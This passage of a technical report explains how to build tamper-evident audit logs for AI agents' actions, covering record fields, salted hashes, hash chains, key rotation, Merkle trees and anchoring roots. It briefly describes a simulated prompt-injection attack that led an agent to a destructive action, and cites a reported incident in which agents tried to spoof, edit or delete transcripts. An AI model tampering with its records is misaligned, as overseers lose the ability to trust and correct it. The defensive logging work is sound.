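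The log's specification should also name the exact set of rules, because "deterministic CBOR" is ambiguous. The documentation for cbor2, a CBOR software library, notes that the CBOR standard defines two ways of sorting entries. For example, the number 100 is encoded as the bytes 18 64 and −1 as the single byte 20. Comparing byte by byte puts 100 first, while sorting by length puts −1 first. The documentation gets this example backwards, so the mistake is easy to make. An operator can catch such mistakes by publishing a few sample events with their expected bytes and hashes.

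For a new log, deterministic CBOR is probably the better choice because it handles large numbers and raw bytes without workarounds. Lundblade's draft is unfinished, but its deterministic rules differ from the existing standard's main set only in how they treat "not a number" values. Rundgren now prefers CBOR too. McNally quotes a message in which Rundgren writes that his own JSON scheme works but "has not gained much traction", and calls its restrictions on data "crippling". JSON is still workable for an operator whose software already uses it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, hashes canonical JSON in its audit chain.

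### Fields for an agent's actions

Kao's eight fields suit a computing job that takes data in and produces a result. After an agent does something harmful, investigators also want to know what the model proposed, which rule allowed it and whether a person approved it. The Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields designed around these questions.

| Agent Flight Recorder | Contents | Nearest field in Kao's layout |
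|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Output of the preceding model call |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the action, their verdicts and version | Policy |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the person saw | None |
| Execution | The command that actually ran | Input |
| Effects | The result, the changes made, or the error | Output |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live system | Input, in part |
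| Code provenance | Versions of the agent, its tools and its add-ons | Code |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, and with what authority | None |

Recording intent and execution separately lets an investigator tell whether the model proposed a destructive command or the harness altered a harmless one. The approval field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend including a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. At the hospital, a doctor could sign the dose with a key on a staff card, which would prevent a faulty harness from recording an approval that no doctor gave. The intent field excludes the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning can contain private information and some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

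The two designs also hash their fields differently. The Agent Flight Recorder encodes all eight fields together and computes one hash. Its evidence record contains this hash, an event number, a link to the previous record, and some readable details such as the time and the tool's name. An auditor can therefore quickly find every call to a given tool, but so can anyone else with a copy of the log. A tool name such as "chemotherapy dose calculator" reveals more about a patient than the length of the record would. Because there is only one hash, the auditor also has to see the full payload to check any part of it. With Kao's layout, the hospital can disclose only the code version, and the auditor can check it against the signed hash.

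Structured fields make investigation easier once the auditor has the payloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack in which a document contained malicious instructions for the agent, then looked for the safety check that had evaluated the destructive action. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. They caution that the result partly reflects their search software, and they wrote both the scenarios and the queries. The structured events averaged 476 bytes, compared with 272 for the plain JSON logs, but they also contained more information, so the difference doesn't show that CBOR is bulkier.

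An operator can combine the designs. If the hospital adds the proposed action, the approval, the sources and the delegation to Kao's eight fields, the record has twelve fields and takes up 448 bytes. The four extra hashes use 11 GB of storage a day, which is modest given that they let the hospital prove separately what a doctor approved.

### Hiding short values with salts

The fields Kao calls "commitments" are plain hashes, which hide their inputs only if nobody can guess those inputs. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100. An attacker can hash all 83 possibilities and see which one matches. A ten-digit patient number has ten billion possibilities, which take ten seconds to try at a billion hashes a second, and a good graphics card is faster than that. Long inputs can be vulnerable too. If the hospital builds its prompts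 from a template, an attacker who knows the template has to guess only the parts that vary.

Equal values also produce equal hashes. If a field is a hash of the patient number alone, it has the same 32 bytes in every record for that patient, and an observer can count the patient's events without knowing who the patient is. An empty value is recognizable in any log, because the SHA-256 hash of an empty string always begins e3b0c442. Kao's threat model includes an attacker who tries to correlate records with sensitive events, but none of the three theorems covers this attack. Kao leaves the encodings to designers and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy.

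The solution is to add a salt, a random value that the recorder hashes together with the data. The RFC Editor's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a 2025 specification for digital credentials, uses salts so that people can reveal parts of a credential without exposing the rest. Whoever reveals a value also reveals its salt, and the recipient hashes the two together to check them. OpenWallet Foundation Labs says each salt must have at least 128 bits of randomness and must never be reused. An attacker then has to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts to test a single guess. The hospital can store the salt as part of the event, so the same event still gives the same bytes and both of Kao's proofs still apply.

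One salt per event protects against outsiders, but not against an auditor who may see only part of the event. When the hospital reveals the model's reply, it also has to reveal the salt, which the auditor can use to guess the patient number in another field. Each field therefore needs its own salt. Eight salts of 16 bytes would add 128 bytes per event to the payload store. To save space, the recorder can keep one secret per event, derive the eight salts from it with a keyed hash, and disclose only the salts that the auditor needs.

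Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar derivation to give each event its own encryption key, so that an operator can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor. However, an auditor who obtains the master key for a batch can open every event in it. Encryption also doesn't prevent someone from guessing a payload and checking the guess against the evidence record, which contains the hash of the unencrypted payload. An operator whose payloads are predictable should include a random value in each.

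Salts make the log harder to search because the same value has a different hash in every record. If a vendor announces that one version of its model gave dangerous advice, an auditor with a copy of an unsalted log can hash the version name once and look for matches among the day's 86.4 million records. With a salted log, the auditor has to obtain millions of salts or ask the hospital for a list of the affected records. The auditor could check each record on the list but could not tell whether the hospital had left any out.

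For this reason, the hospital should salt only the fields it needs to hide. The context, input and output fields contain patient data and need salts. The model, code, policy and environment fields usually have the same values for thousands of patients, so they don't need salts unless a value reveals a diagnosis, as a policy for a rare disease might. *Mandato* (2026), another system for authorizing agents' actions, goes further and hashes only the sensitive arguments of a call, leaving the others readable.

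Salts also complicate the use of a second writer. If the recorder and the second writer each choose their own salts, their hashes will differ even when they saw the same event, so they have to share the salts or compare the payloads directly.

### What fixed-size records leave exposed

Fixed-size records and salts do not hide the number or timing of events, and the timing can be revealing. A 40-second pause in the middle of a request probably means the service was waiting for a doctor. The hospital can blur the timing by releasing records once a minute, but this lengthens the exposure window. It can also add 320-byte dummy records to disguise the number of events.

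Padding the files in the payload store either hides their sizes only partly or takes a lot of storage. Rounding each payload up to the next power of two at most doubles the storage, but a 50-megabyte scan will still be far larger than a one-word answer. Padding every payload to 50 megabytes would hide the difference completely but take up 4.3 petabytes a day. Restricting access to the store is more practical for most operators.

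The hospital must also keep the payloads, because verification starts from the original event. Without the payload and its salts, an auditor can still check the signature and the record's place in the chain, but this shows only that the recorder signed something at that point, not what it signed. *aiAuthZ* uses this property to erase old payloads while keeping the chain verifiable. A dishonest operator can also exploit it by deleting the payload of an embarrassing recommendation and claiming it was lost, while the log remains valid. Auditors should therefore choose for themselves which payloads to request and treat any unexplained loss as suspicious.

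Separate fields limit the damage from an accidental loss. If the hospital loses only the scan that went into a model call, the auditor can't complete the verification as Kao defines it. But the auditor can still check the other seven fields, including the model's reply, because the signature covers the stored hashes rather than the scan.

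## Chaining the records and protecting the signing key

Each signature protects only one record, so if an intruder at the hospital deletes a signed record, the other signatures remain valid. To make deletions detectable, the recorder also links the records in a hash chain. Kao's proof that a chain tip fits only one sequence of records needs a small repair, and it doesn't cover an intruder who steals the signing key. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the recorder has to keep replacing its key, a method that dates from the 1990s.

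### What a chain detects

In the hospital's three-record chain, r₁ is the model's recommendation, r₂ the interaction check and r₃ the doctor's approval. The recorder starts from ℓ₀, a string of 256 zeros, and computes each link as ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ rⱼ). It stores each link beside its record and sends ℓ₃ to a time-stamping company. The table shows what an auditor finds after four kinds of tampering.

| Tampering | What the auditor computes | Detected from the log alone? | Detected with the company's copy of ℓ₃? |
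|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits r₂ and leaves the links alone | A second link that differs from the stored ℓ₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes r₂ and ℓ₂ | H(ℓ₁ ‖ r₃), which differs from the stored ℓ₃ | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes r₃ and ℓ₃ | ℓ₂, which matches the stored ℓ₂ | No | Yes |
| Someone edits r₂ and recomputes ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ | Links that all match the stored ones | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, the auditor can also see where the problem starts. In the last case, the auditor can tell from the company's copy that the log has changed, but not which record changed.

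Hashing needs no key, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute the links. Signatures make this harder. In Kao's eight-field layout, each signed record contains a hash of the previous tip. If an intruder deletes r₂, the hash in r₃ no longer matches r₁, and the intruder can't correct r₃ without the private key. But the intruder can still delete records from the end of the log without breaking the chain, because no later record refers to them.

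The hospital has the signing key, so it can rewrite any record in the log. Kao's prototype generates about 280,000 signed records a second on a 16-core server. At that rate, the hospital could rebuild a day's log of 86.4 million records in just over five minutes.

### What Kao's theorem proves

In Kao's "non-equivocation" game, the attacker wins by finding two different sequences of records with the same tip. Forks are still possible because they have different tips. But if the regulator and a patient's lawyer hold the same tip, they can be confident that only one sequence of records fits it.

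For two different sequences of equal length, the proof works backward from the tip. Suppose two three-record chains both end in ℓ₃. If their last records or the links before them differ, two different inputs have the same hash, which is a collision. If both are the same, the same comparison applies one step earlier. Because the sequences differ somewhere, repeating this comparison must eventually reach a collision.

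Kao's first paper bounds the attacker's chance of winning by n times the chance of finding a collision, where n is the length of the longer sequence. Kao assumes n is at most a million, but the hospital's log passes that length in 17 minutes. For a full day's log, the factor of n would lower a 128-bit security level to about 102 bits. As in the binding proof, the factor comes from guessing where the collision lies. Kao's companion paper removes the factor.

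Both papers make a mistake when the sequences have different lengths. Suppose someone knows a record v for which H(ℓ₀ ‖ v) = ℓ₀, where ℓ₀ is the all-zero start. Then the sequences (v, e) and (e) have the same tip, H(ℓ₀ ‖ e), because the first link of the longer chain is ℓ₀ again. There is no collision, because both tips are hashes of the same input. The hospital could add v to the front of its log, or remove it, without changing the tip.

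The companion paper argues that a chain that returns to an earlier value yields a collision. This is true if the earlier value was computed by the hash, but the argument doesn't cover ℓ₀, which the designer chose. The first paper treats H(ℓₘ ‖ e) = ℓₘ as a collision, although it involves only one input.

Collision resistance alone doesn't rule out such a v. For example, suppose a function puts a 1 in front of every SHA-256 hash, except that it returns all zeros for one chosen input. Finding a collision in this function is as hard as finding one in SHA-256, yet its designer knows an input that gives all zeros. The theorem therefore needs a second assumption, that nobody can find an input whose hash is ℓ₀. This is very plausible for SHA-256, since a generic search would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so the gap in the proof doesn't give anyone a practical attack.

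The repair is cheap enough to make anyway. The recorder hashes in a sequence number of fixed length:

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ j ‖ rⱼ).

If a two-record chain and a one-record chain now have the same tip, their last inputs contain different sequence numbers, 2 and 1, so this is a collision and the second assumption is no longer necessary. Hashing the total length together with the final link works too, but sequence numbers also let a verifier distinguish a gap in the numbering from a broken link, as in *aiAuthZ*, which hashes them into its chain.

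A designer also has to decide whether the chain covers the signatures. Kao's first paper chains only the hashed fields, while the companion paper chains the fields and the signature together. If the chain covers only the fields, an anchored tip shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not that anyone had signed it by then. Including the signature lets the anchor date it too, which remains useful evidence if someone steals the key later. But the recorder then has to finish each signature before it can compute the next link, so it can't sign several records of one chain in parallel. Kao's prototype signs about 35,000 records a second on a single thread, far more than the hospital's 1,000, so the hospital should chain both.

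### Replacing the key after every record

An intruder who copies the recorder's private key at 2:55 p.m. can sign new versions of any earlier record. With hourly anchors, nearly an hour's records may have no protection other than their signatures. Kao's first paper leaves key theft during operation to future work. The companion paper assumes that the key is stored in a TEE or a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the recorder can still send false records to the device for signing.

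A log has forward security if stealing today's key doesn't let anyone forge yesterday's records. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied this idea to access logs using message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and the checker recomputes the tag with the same key.

Schneier and Kelsey published a similar design in 1998. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with a shared secret key A₀. For each record j, the logging machine takes these steps:

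1. It computes the next link of the hash chain.
2. It computes a MAC of that link with the current key Aⱼ and stores the tag with the record.
3. It hashes Aⱼ, together with a fixed label, to get Aⱼ₊₁.
4. It overwrites Aⱼ with Aⱼ₊₁.

Suppose an intruder breaks in after the doctor's approval, record 3. He finds A₄, but he would have to reverse the hash function to get A₃ or A₂. If he changes the interaction check in record 2, every link from that record onward changes, and he can't compute the new tags for records 2 and 3. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can recompute every key and find the mismatch. Each tag is a MAC over a link of the chain, so one valid tag also authenticates all the records before it.

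The intruder can write whatever he likes from record 4 onward, and he can also change record 3 if he arrives before the machine has overwritten A₃. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) discusses an attack on systems that queue entries before processing them, in which the intruder takes control of the machine while the evidence of the break-in is still in the queue. An AI recorder should therefore compute the tag and replace the key as soon as an event arrives, even if it writes to disk in batches.

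### Detecting a missing end

Forward security doesn't by itself reveal that records have been deleted from the end of a log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, an intruder can delete the last hundred records, and the tags on the remaining records will still be correct. To make this detectable, the machine writes a closing record when it closes the log, then deletes its final key. The intruder can't write a valid closing record at an earlier position, because the key for that position is gone. But an AI service that runs all day may not close its log for months, and until then the log has no closing record.

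Zhao and colleagues address this problem in Nitro, a logging system for Linux that records the requests programs make to the operating system. Nitro keeps a running tag T in memory and updates it for each record M:

T ← T ⊕ MAC(K, M),

where K is the current key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. It then derives a new key from a secret state, replaces the state too, and overwrites the old values. To remove record 1,000 from the running tag, an intruder would need that record's MAC, and Nitro has already erased the key.

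With a single running tag, an auditor can tell that the log has changed but not where. Nitro therefore periodically saves an encrypted copy of the tag to the log. If the tag for record 900 were readable, an intruder could delete records 901 to 1,000 and present the old tag as the current one. Zhao and colleagues show that KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags unencrypted, is open to this attack. Nitro encrypts each saved tag by combining it with a random-looking mask derived from the secret state, then overwrites that state. The auditor can recompute the mask from the initial state, which the intruder doesn't have.

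Zhao and colleagues define this security as a game called forward authenticity:

1. The attacker chooses a list of q records.
2. The game picks a secret initial key and state, computes the tags and encrypts all the intermediate ones.
3. The attacker receives the encrypted tags, the final tag, and the current key and state.
4. The attacker outputs a list of records and a final tag.

The attacker wins if the tag is correct for his list but the list doesn't begin with the original q records intact. Adding records after them doesn't count as a win, because he can do that with the current key. An attacker can beat KennyLoggings every time by submitting a shortened list and its stored tag. Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker can beat Nitro's design only by breaking the function that generates the keys and tags or by guessing a tag. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a guess succeeds about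 once in 18 billion billion attempts. The attacker can't test his guesses himself, because only the auditor can recompute the erased keys.

The saved tags also help the auditor recover part of a damaged log. Suppose Nitro saved a tag every hundred records and an intruder changed record 950. The tags up to record 900 would match but the tag for record 1,000 wouldn't, so the auditor could rely on the first 900 records. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder may alter everything still stored on the machine, so recovery is most useful when the machine quickly copies its records to storage that nobody can rewrite.

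### Letting other people check the tags

Only someone who knows the secret key can check a MAC, and that person could also have created it. If the regulator and a patient's lawyer both want to check the hospital's log, both need the initial secret, and either could then forge the whole log. A MAC therefore can't settle a dispute between the hospital and its auditor.

MACs also offer little protection against the operator. In Nitro, the auditor chooses the initial state and key and places them in the server's memory. The hospital owns the server, so it could copy both before the first event. All these designs depend on the recorder erasing its old keys, which an outsider can't observe.

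Public-key signatures remove the need to share a secret. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) combined forward security with public verification, so that people can check a log without being able to create one. An operator can get both properties by using each signing key only for a short time and then erasing it. Signatures take more computation than MACs, but they are the better choice for a log that several parties may need to check. MACs suit a single trusted auditor, or a machine that produces too many events to sign individually.

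### Handling concurrent events

Agents often call several tools at once. Suppose the hospital's service starts the interaction check and a search of the patient's history together, and both results arrive after record 500. If two recorder processes each read ℓ₅₀₀ and add a record to it, the log has two versions of ℓ₅₀₁, which looks just like a fork even though nobody has tampered with anything.

The simplest solution is to let only one process write to the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this in the Agent Flight Recorder and give each event a number from a counter. The numbers show the order in which the recorder handled the events, which may differ from the order of cause and effect. Events that ran at the same time can therefore share a group label, so that an auditor doesn't conclude that the history search influenced the interaction check just because the search has a lower number.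 Their recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, which in principle allows some 20,000 events a second, so one writer is enough for the hospital.

At higher rates, an operator can use several chains. Nitro keeps a separate tag, key and state for each processor core, which is one reason it runs faster than earlier designs. In the proof, this multiplies the attacker's chance of success by the number of cores, which was 36 on the test machine. It also increases the secret data in memory to about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB in KennyLoggings.

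For an investigator, the bigger problem is that separate chains don't establish the order of events across cores. If one chain contains the approval and another the prescription, they have to rely on the machine's clock to tell which came first. Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to link logs on different machines that also works here. The first recorder sends its current link to the second. The second records it and replies with its own current link, which the first then records. Everything in the first log before the exchange must then precede everything in the second log after it. An operator that needs to prove the order of approvals and actions could also keep both in the same chain and use separate chains only for unrelated requests.

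The operator should also deposit a list of its chains with an outside party. Otherwise, it could discard an entire chain and deny that the chain existed.

### Restarting after a crash

A crash can destroy records the machine hasn't yet written to disk, so an auditor has to tolerate some losses. In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) consider an intruder who exploits this tolerance by deleting records and then crashing the machine. If temporary memory can hold up to 500 events, they treat the last 500 events in the recovered file as unreliable and assume that another 500 after them may be missing. At the hospital, this would cover a full second of activity. Nitro's game doesn't include this attack, because it assumes that the auditor always receives a final tag, and a crash can erase that tag from memory.

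Avizheh and colleagues use two keys to limit how much an intruder can hide. The first changes after every record and the second at random intervals. Both sit in a small protected memory that the intruder can read only after taking over the system. A crash during an update can plausibly destroy the first key, but the second is rarely changing at that moment. If the log ends before the second key's latest change, and a normal crash could not explain the missing records, the verifier knows that someone removed them. They also show that some protected memory is necessary, because otherwise an intruder could save the log and its keys and restore them later.

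A recorder can reduce the allowance for lost events by saving each record to disk before the action goes ahead, as Shaw's authorization service does. After a crash, it should continue from the last saved link and write a restart record containing the time, the last sequence number and the reason for the stop, if known. Immediately anchoring this record prevents the operator from changing its account of the crash later. The recorder should never start again from ℓ₀, because the operator could then drop the old chain without breaking the new one.

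Restoring the recorder from a backup is also risky. The backup may contain an old tip, which would make the recorder reuse sequence numbers and accidentally create a fork. It may also contain keys that the recorder was supposed to have erased, and anyone who steals the backup could forge the records those keys protected. The operator should exclude the keys from backups and virtual machine snapshots. A recorder inside a TEE can lose its keys when it restarts, so the operator needs a separate recovery plan for that case.

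### Rotating the signing key

With signatures, the hospital can limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating its keys every minute. The recorder generates a new key pair, uses the old private key to sign the new public key together with the current chain tip, and then erases the old private key. It logs each signed handover, so an auditor who trusts the first public key can follow the handovers to the latest one. A thief who copies the current key can forge at most the last minute's records, about 60,000, plus anything written afterward. Without rotation, he could forge up to an hour's worth. Rotation doesn't stop the hospital itself from forging records, because it can keep the old keys instead of erasing them.

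If a crash destroys the current private key, no old key can sign the handover to a new one, so the hospital has to register a new public key and the restart record with an outside party. Without this step, an intruder could cut the log short and continue it under a new key.

When the hospital discovers that a key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key and decide which records are still reliable. The log may give the wrong time for the break-in, because, as Schneier and Kelsey warn, an attacker could take over a machine unnoticed and record a fake attack hours later to make the records from those hours appear trustworthy. The auditor should therefore rely only on records that an anchor or a key that has since been erased protected before the earliest plausible time of the break-in.

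## Batching records into Merkle trees and anchoring the roots

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without reading every later record in the chain. The recorder collects consecutive records into a batch, or epoch, builds a tree over the batch, and deposits the root with an outside party. The tree is easy to build, though one common shortcut lets two different batches share a root. Choosing the outside party takes more thought, because some anchors prove when a record existed but don't expose an operator that keeps two histories.

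### Checking one record by hand

Nobody wants to compute SHA-256 on paper, so this example uses a toy hash. Each record is a number. To hash a record, multiply it by 7 and keep the last two digits. To hash two neighboring hashes together, compute 3 × left + 7 × right + 1 and again keep the last two digits. Eight records give this tree:

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Records | 12, 25, 31, 45, 52, 66, 77, 94 |
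| Hashes of records | 84, 75, 17, 15, 64, 62, 39, 58 |
| Hashes of pairs | 78, 57, 27, 24 |
| Hashes of groups of four | 34, 50 |
| Root | 53 |

Suppose the hospital has anchored the root, 53, and an auditor asks for proof that the sixth record, 66, was in the batch. The hospital supplies the record, its position, and the hashes 64, 24 and 34. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. 7 × 66 = 462, so the record's hash is 62.
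2. The hash to its left is 64, and 3 × 64 + 7 × 62 + 1 = 627, which gives 27.
3. The hash to the right of that pair is 24, and 3 × 27 + 7 × 24 + 1 = 250, which gives 50.
4. The hash to the left of that group is 34, and 3 × 34 + 7 × 50 + 1 = 453, which gives 53, the anchored root.

If someone had changed the record to 67, the same steps would end at 82. The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a forger could quickly find a false record that also leads to 53, but that search is infeasible with SHA-256.

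The auditor uses the record's position to determine which side each hash goes on. Counting from zero, the sixth record is number 5, or 101 in binary. The auditor reads the digits from right to left, putting the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. The proof therefore establishes the record's place in the batch as well as its content. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, uses the same left-right rule, with an adjustment for trees whose size isn't a power of two.

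A batch of 10,000 records needs proofs of up to 14 hashes, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384). At 32 bytes per hash, a proof is at most 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports measuring this size in PunkGo, a program that records AI agents' actions on a user's computer.

### Giving each batch its own root

The toy tree uses different formulas for records and pairs. If a real tree uses the same function for both, an attacker can join two neighboring hashes into a 64-byte string and present the string as a record. A batch of eight records then has the same root as a made-up batch of four such strings, and the attacker doesn't need a hash collision. The IETF specification prevents this by putting a different byte in front of each kind of input:

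record hash = H(00 ‖ record)

pair hash = H(01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Bitcoin's tree has no such prefixes. Bitslog's *Leaf node weakness in Bitcoin Merkle tree design* (2018) estimates that an attacker could exploit this against lightweight wallets, which rely on Merkle proofs, with about $3 million and 2⁶⁹ to 2⁷³ attempts. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* describes how forged proofs of nonexistent Bitcoin transactions could remove everyone's voting power in a system called Core Chain.

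Fixed-size evidence records give some protection, because an auditor would notice that a 64-byte string isn't a 320-byte record. But an auditor who receives only the record's hash can't check the record's length. The prefixes take up no storage, so an AI log should use them even with fixed-size records.

Batches with an odd number of records cause a different problem. Some software copies the last hash to make the number even. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, explained that the batches a, b, c and a, b, c, c then have the same root. The software hashes c with a copy of itself in the first batch and with the real second c in the other. The same thing happens higher up the tree, so a, b, c, d, e, f has the same root as a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f.

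In Bitcoin, an attacker could duplicate transactions within a valid block to make an invalid block with the same hash. A computer that received the invalid block would reject it, then never request the valid one because the matching hash made it seem that the computer already had that block. The developers kept the tree and fixed this by making the software reject blocks with duplicate transactions. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists a 2026 formal verification of the duplicate check.

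If c records a dose at the hospital, the hospital could show one auditor a batch with one dose and another auditor a batch with two, and both would match the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder copies the last leaf whenever the number of events isn't a power of two, as in the 100-event epochs they tested. Its events have sequence numbers, so an auditor who reads the whole batch would notice the repetition, but one who checks only a single inclusion proof would not.

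The IETF specification builds the tree without copying any records. It splits a batch at the largest power of two smaller than its size. With three records a, b and c, it hashes a and b together, then hashes the result with c. Seven records split into four and three. The number of records determines the shape of the tree, so the operator should anchor that number along with the root.

### Proving that the log has only grown

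An auditor who received a root last month also needs to know that today's log still begins with the same records. A consistency proof shows this without revealing any of them. Suppose the auditor received the toy log's root when the log had six records. The tree splits them into groups of four and two, whose hashes are 34 and 27. The old root is therefore 92, from 3 × 34 + 7 × 27 + 1 = 292. The log now has eight records and its root is 53.

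The hospital supplies 34, 27 and 24. The auditor combines 34 with 27 and gets the old root, 92. The auditor then combines 27 with 24 to get 50, and 34 with 50 to get the new root, 53. The hashes 34 and 27 cover all six old records and appear in both calculations, so those records haven't changed. If the hospital had edited the second record in the meantime, the hash 34 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots unless the hospital had found a collision.

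A consistency proof for a log of n records contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For one day of the hospital's records (86.4 million), that is at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

This method requires a single tree that keeps growing. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead build a separate tree for each epoch and link the roots in a chain. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, its epoch root is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

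with 32 zero bytes in place of the previous root for the first epoch. The recorder anchors only Rₜ. To check a record, the auditor computes Mₜ from the inclusion proof, takes Rₜ₋₁ from the previous anchor, and hashes the two together. If the hospital deletes epoch 57 entirely, epoch 58 no longer fits onto epoch 56. Each epoch root also commits to all earlier epochs, so if one anchor fails, the next one covers the missed records.

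The disadvantage is that linking two distant anchors requires every Merkle root between them. With 10-second epochs, those roots take up 276 KB for a day and 101 MB for a year, whereas a single tree would need about a kilobyte for a year. An auditor can handle either, but the independent witnesses described below work with a single growing tree.

An operator that chains epoch roots can improve the formula by including the epoch number and the number of records, nₜ, both at a fixed length:

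Rₜ = H(t ‖ nₜ ‖ Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

The count distinguishes a, b, c from a, b, c, c even if the software copies leaves. The epoch number serves the same purpose as the sequence numbers in the hash chain.

### Where to lodge the roots

An operator has to put its anchors where neither its staff nor its agents can rewrite them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. Anchors would have exposed changes to any record anchored beforehand, though they would not have prevented the tampering.

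The table compares five places to lodge a root.

| Anchor | Whom the auditor has to trust | Who can check it | Delay | Cost | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed root sent to the other party | The recipient, to keep its copy | Anyone with the copy and the operator's public key | As long as a message takes | Negligible | The operator sends the root later |
| Timestamp service | The service's key and clock | Anyone who accepts the service's certificate | One request | Low | The operator can use another service |
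| Transparency log with witnesses | The log and its witnesses not to collude | Anyone with their public keys | A few seconds on Rekor v2 | Low | Earlier proofs remain valid if the operator kept them |
| SCITT service | The service, or the auditors who check it | Anyone with the service's public key | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | The operator can register with another service |
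| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse final entries | Anyone who knows the right contract and account | Until the entry is final | Under a cent to several dollars per anchor | New roots wait, and earlier ones remain valid |

Sending a signed root to the other party is the simplest option. If the hospital signs each root and sends it to the regulator, it can't later deny having done so. The regulator must store the copies, and a patient's lawyer has to trust the regulator to produce them. A signed root is an anchor only if it leaves the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, produces digests for checking its logs but relies on trust in AWS. Relying on AWS fails when AWS is a party to the dispute, as it could be over the December 2025 outage, unless the customer saved the digests at the time.

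An RFC 3161 timestamp service receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the time. The token is good evidence of when a root existed, but it doesn't show that the root was the only one. The hospital could request tokens for two versions of epoch 57 within the same second, keep both, and later show whichever suits it. An ordinary timestamp service signs whatever it receives and doesn't publish a list that would reveal the second version.

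A transparency log publishes its entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of the Go programming language's checksum database, which outside parties called witnesses check continuously. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If the log's operator shows different histories to different people, an honest witness signs only one of those histories.

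The hospital could use such a system by posting its roots to somebody else's log, but it could still post two roots for epoch 57. Both would be permanently visible, but someone would have to search the log for the hospital's entries and notice the conflict. Alternatively, the hospital could run its own log as a single growing tree and have witnesses sign the roots directly. This protects better against forks because honest witnesses would refuse to sign a conflicting root, and the witnesses see only hashes.

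These services are still changing. Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs a public transparency log called Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Rekor evolution*, version 1 will remain the default for the foreseeable future, while version 2 is available in production as an option. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes its use in the company's AICR software. Version 2 takes a few seconds to respond because it processes requests in batches, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. It also moves timestamps to a separate public service, and the announcement promised built-in witnessing "soon". Rekor is meant for software signatures, so a hospital should ask before sending it thousands of roots a day.

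Finding dependable witnesses is harder. Google warns users not to rely on its development witnesses at all, since it may reset or withdraw them without notice. IPng Networks limits its testing witness to 10 requests a second, which is ample for one root every ten seconds, and plans to support it until December 2029. According to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, the company's staging witness may well have bugs, and its monitoring doesn't page anyone. A hospital could test its log with these witnesses today, but for production use it would want agreements in which operators promise support.

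Logs also close, so the hospital should store each anchor's proof beside the records it covers. Sigstore periodically starts a new instance of Rekor v2 and freezes the old one, and it tells users to keep the inclusion proof they receive when submitting an entry. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) announced the shutdown of part of a certificate log that had run with 100% uptime. The archive is still available as a torrent.

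SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) turns this kind of log into a general service. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) published the design as an IETF standard in June, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An operator submits a signed statement, which could contain an epoch root. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to its log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a notary.

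The standard was written for software supply chains, though it describes itself as suitable for other supply chains too. It defines an architecture, so the hospital still has to find a provider or persuade an outside party to run the service. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A hospital that wants protection against a service showing conflicting histories should therefore ask for consistency proofs and find out who checks them. It can also register the same statement with a second service.

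A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain, so no single organization can quietly change an old entry. The hospital sends its root to a small program on the chain, called a contract, which stores the root with the sender's account and the time. Many operators would use a layer-2 chain, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on a main chain such as Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that many layer-2 chains depend on a single computer to order transactions, though users can often get around an outage by submitting them through the main chain.

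Any anchor the hospital uses proves only that a record existed by a certain time. Brömme adds that the order of entries on a chain may reflect fees and network delays. An approval's anchor could therefore appear after the anchor of the action it authorized, even if the doctor approved first. The auditor has to get the order of events from the sequence numbers and links inside the log.

### Does a public chain remove the need for prior agreement?

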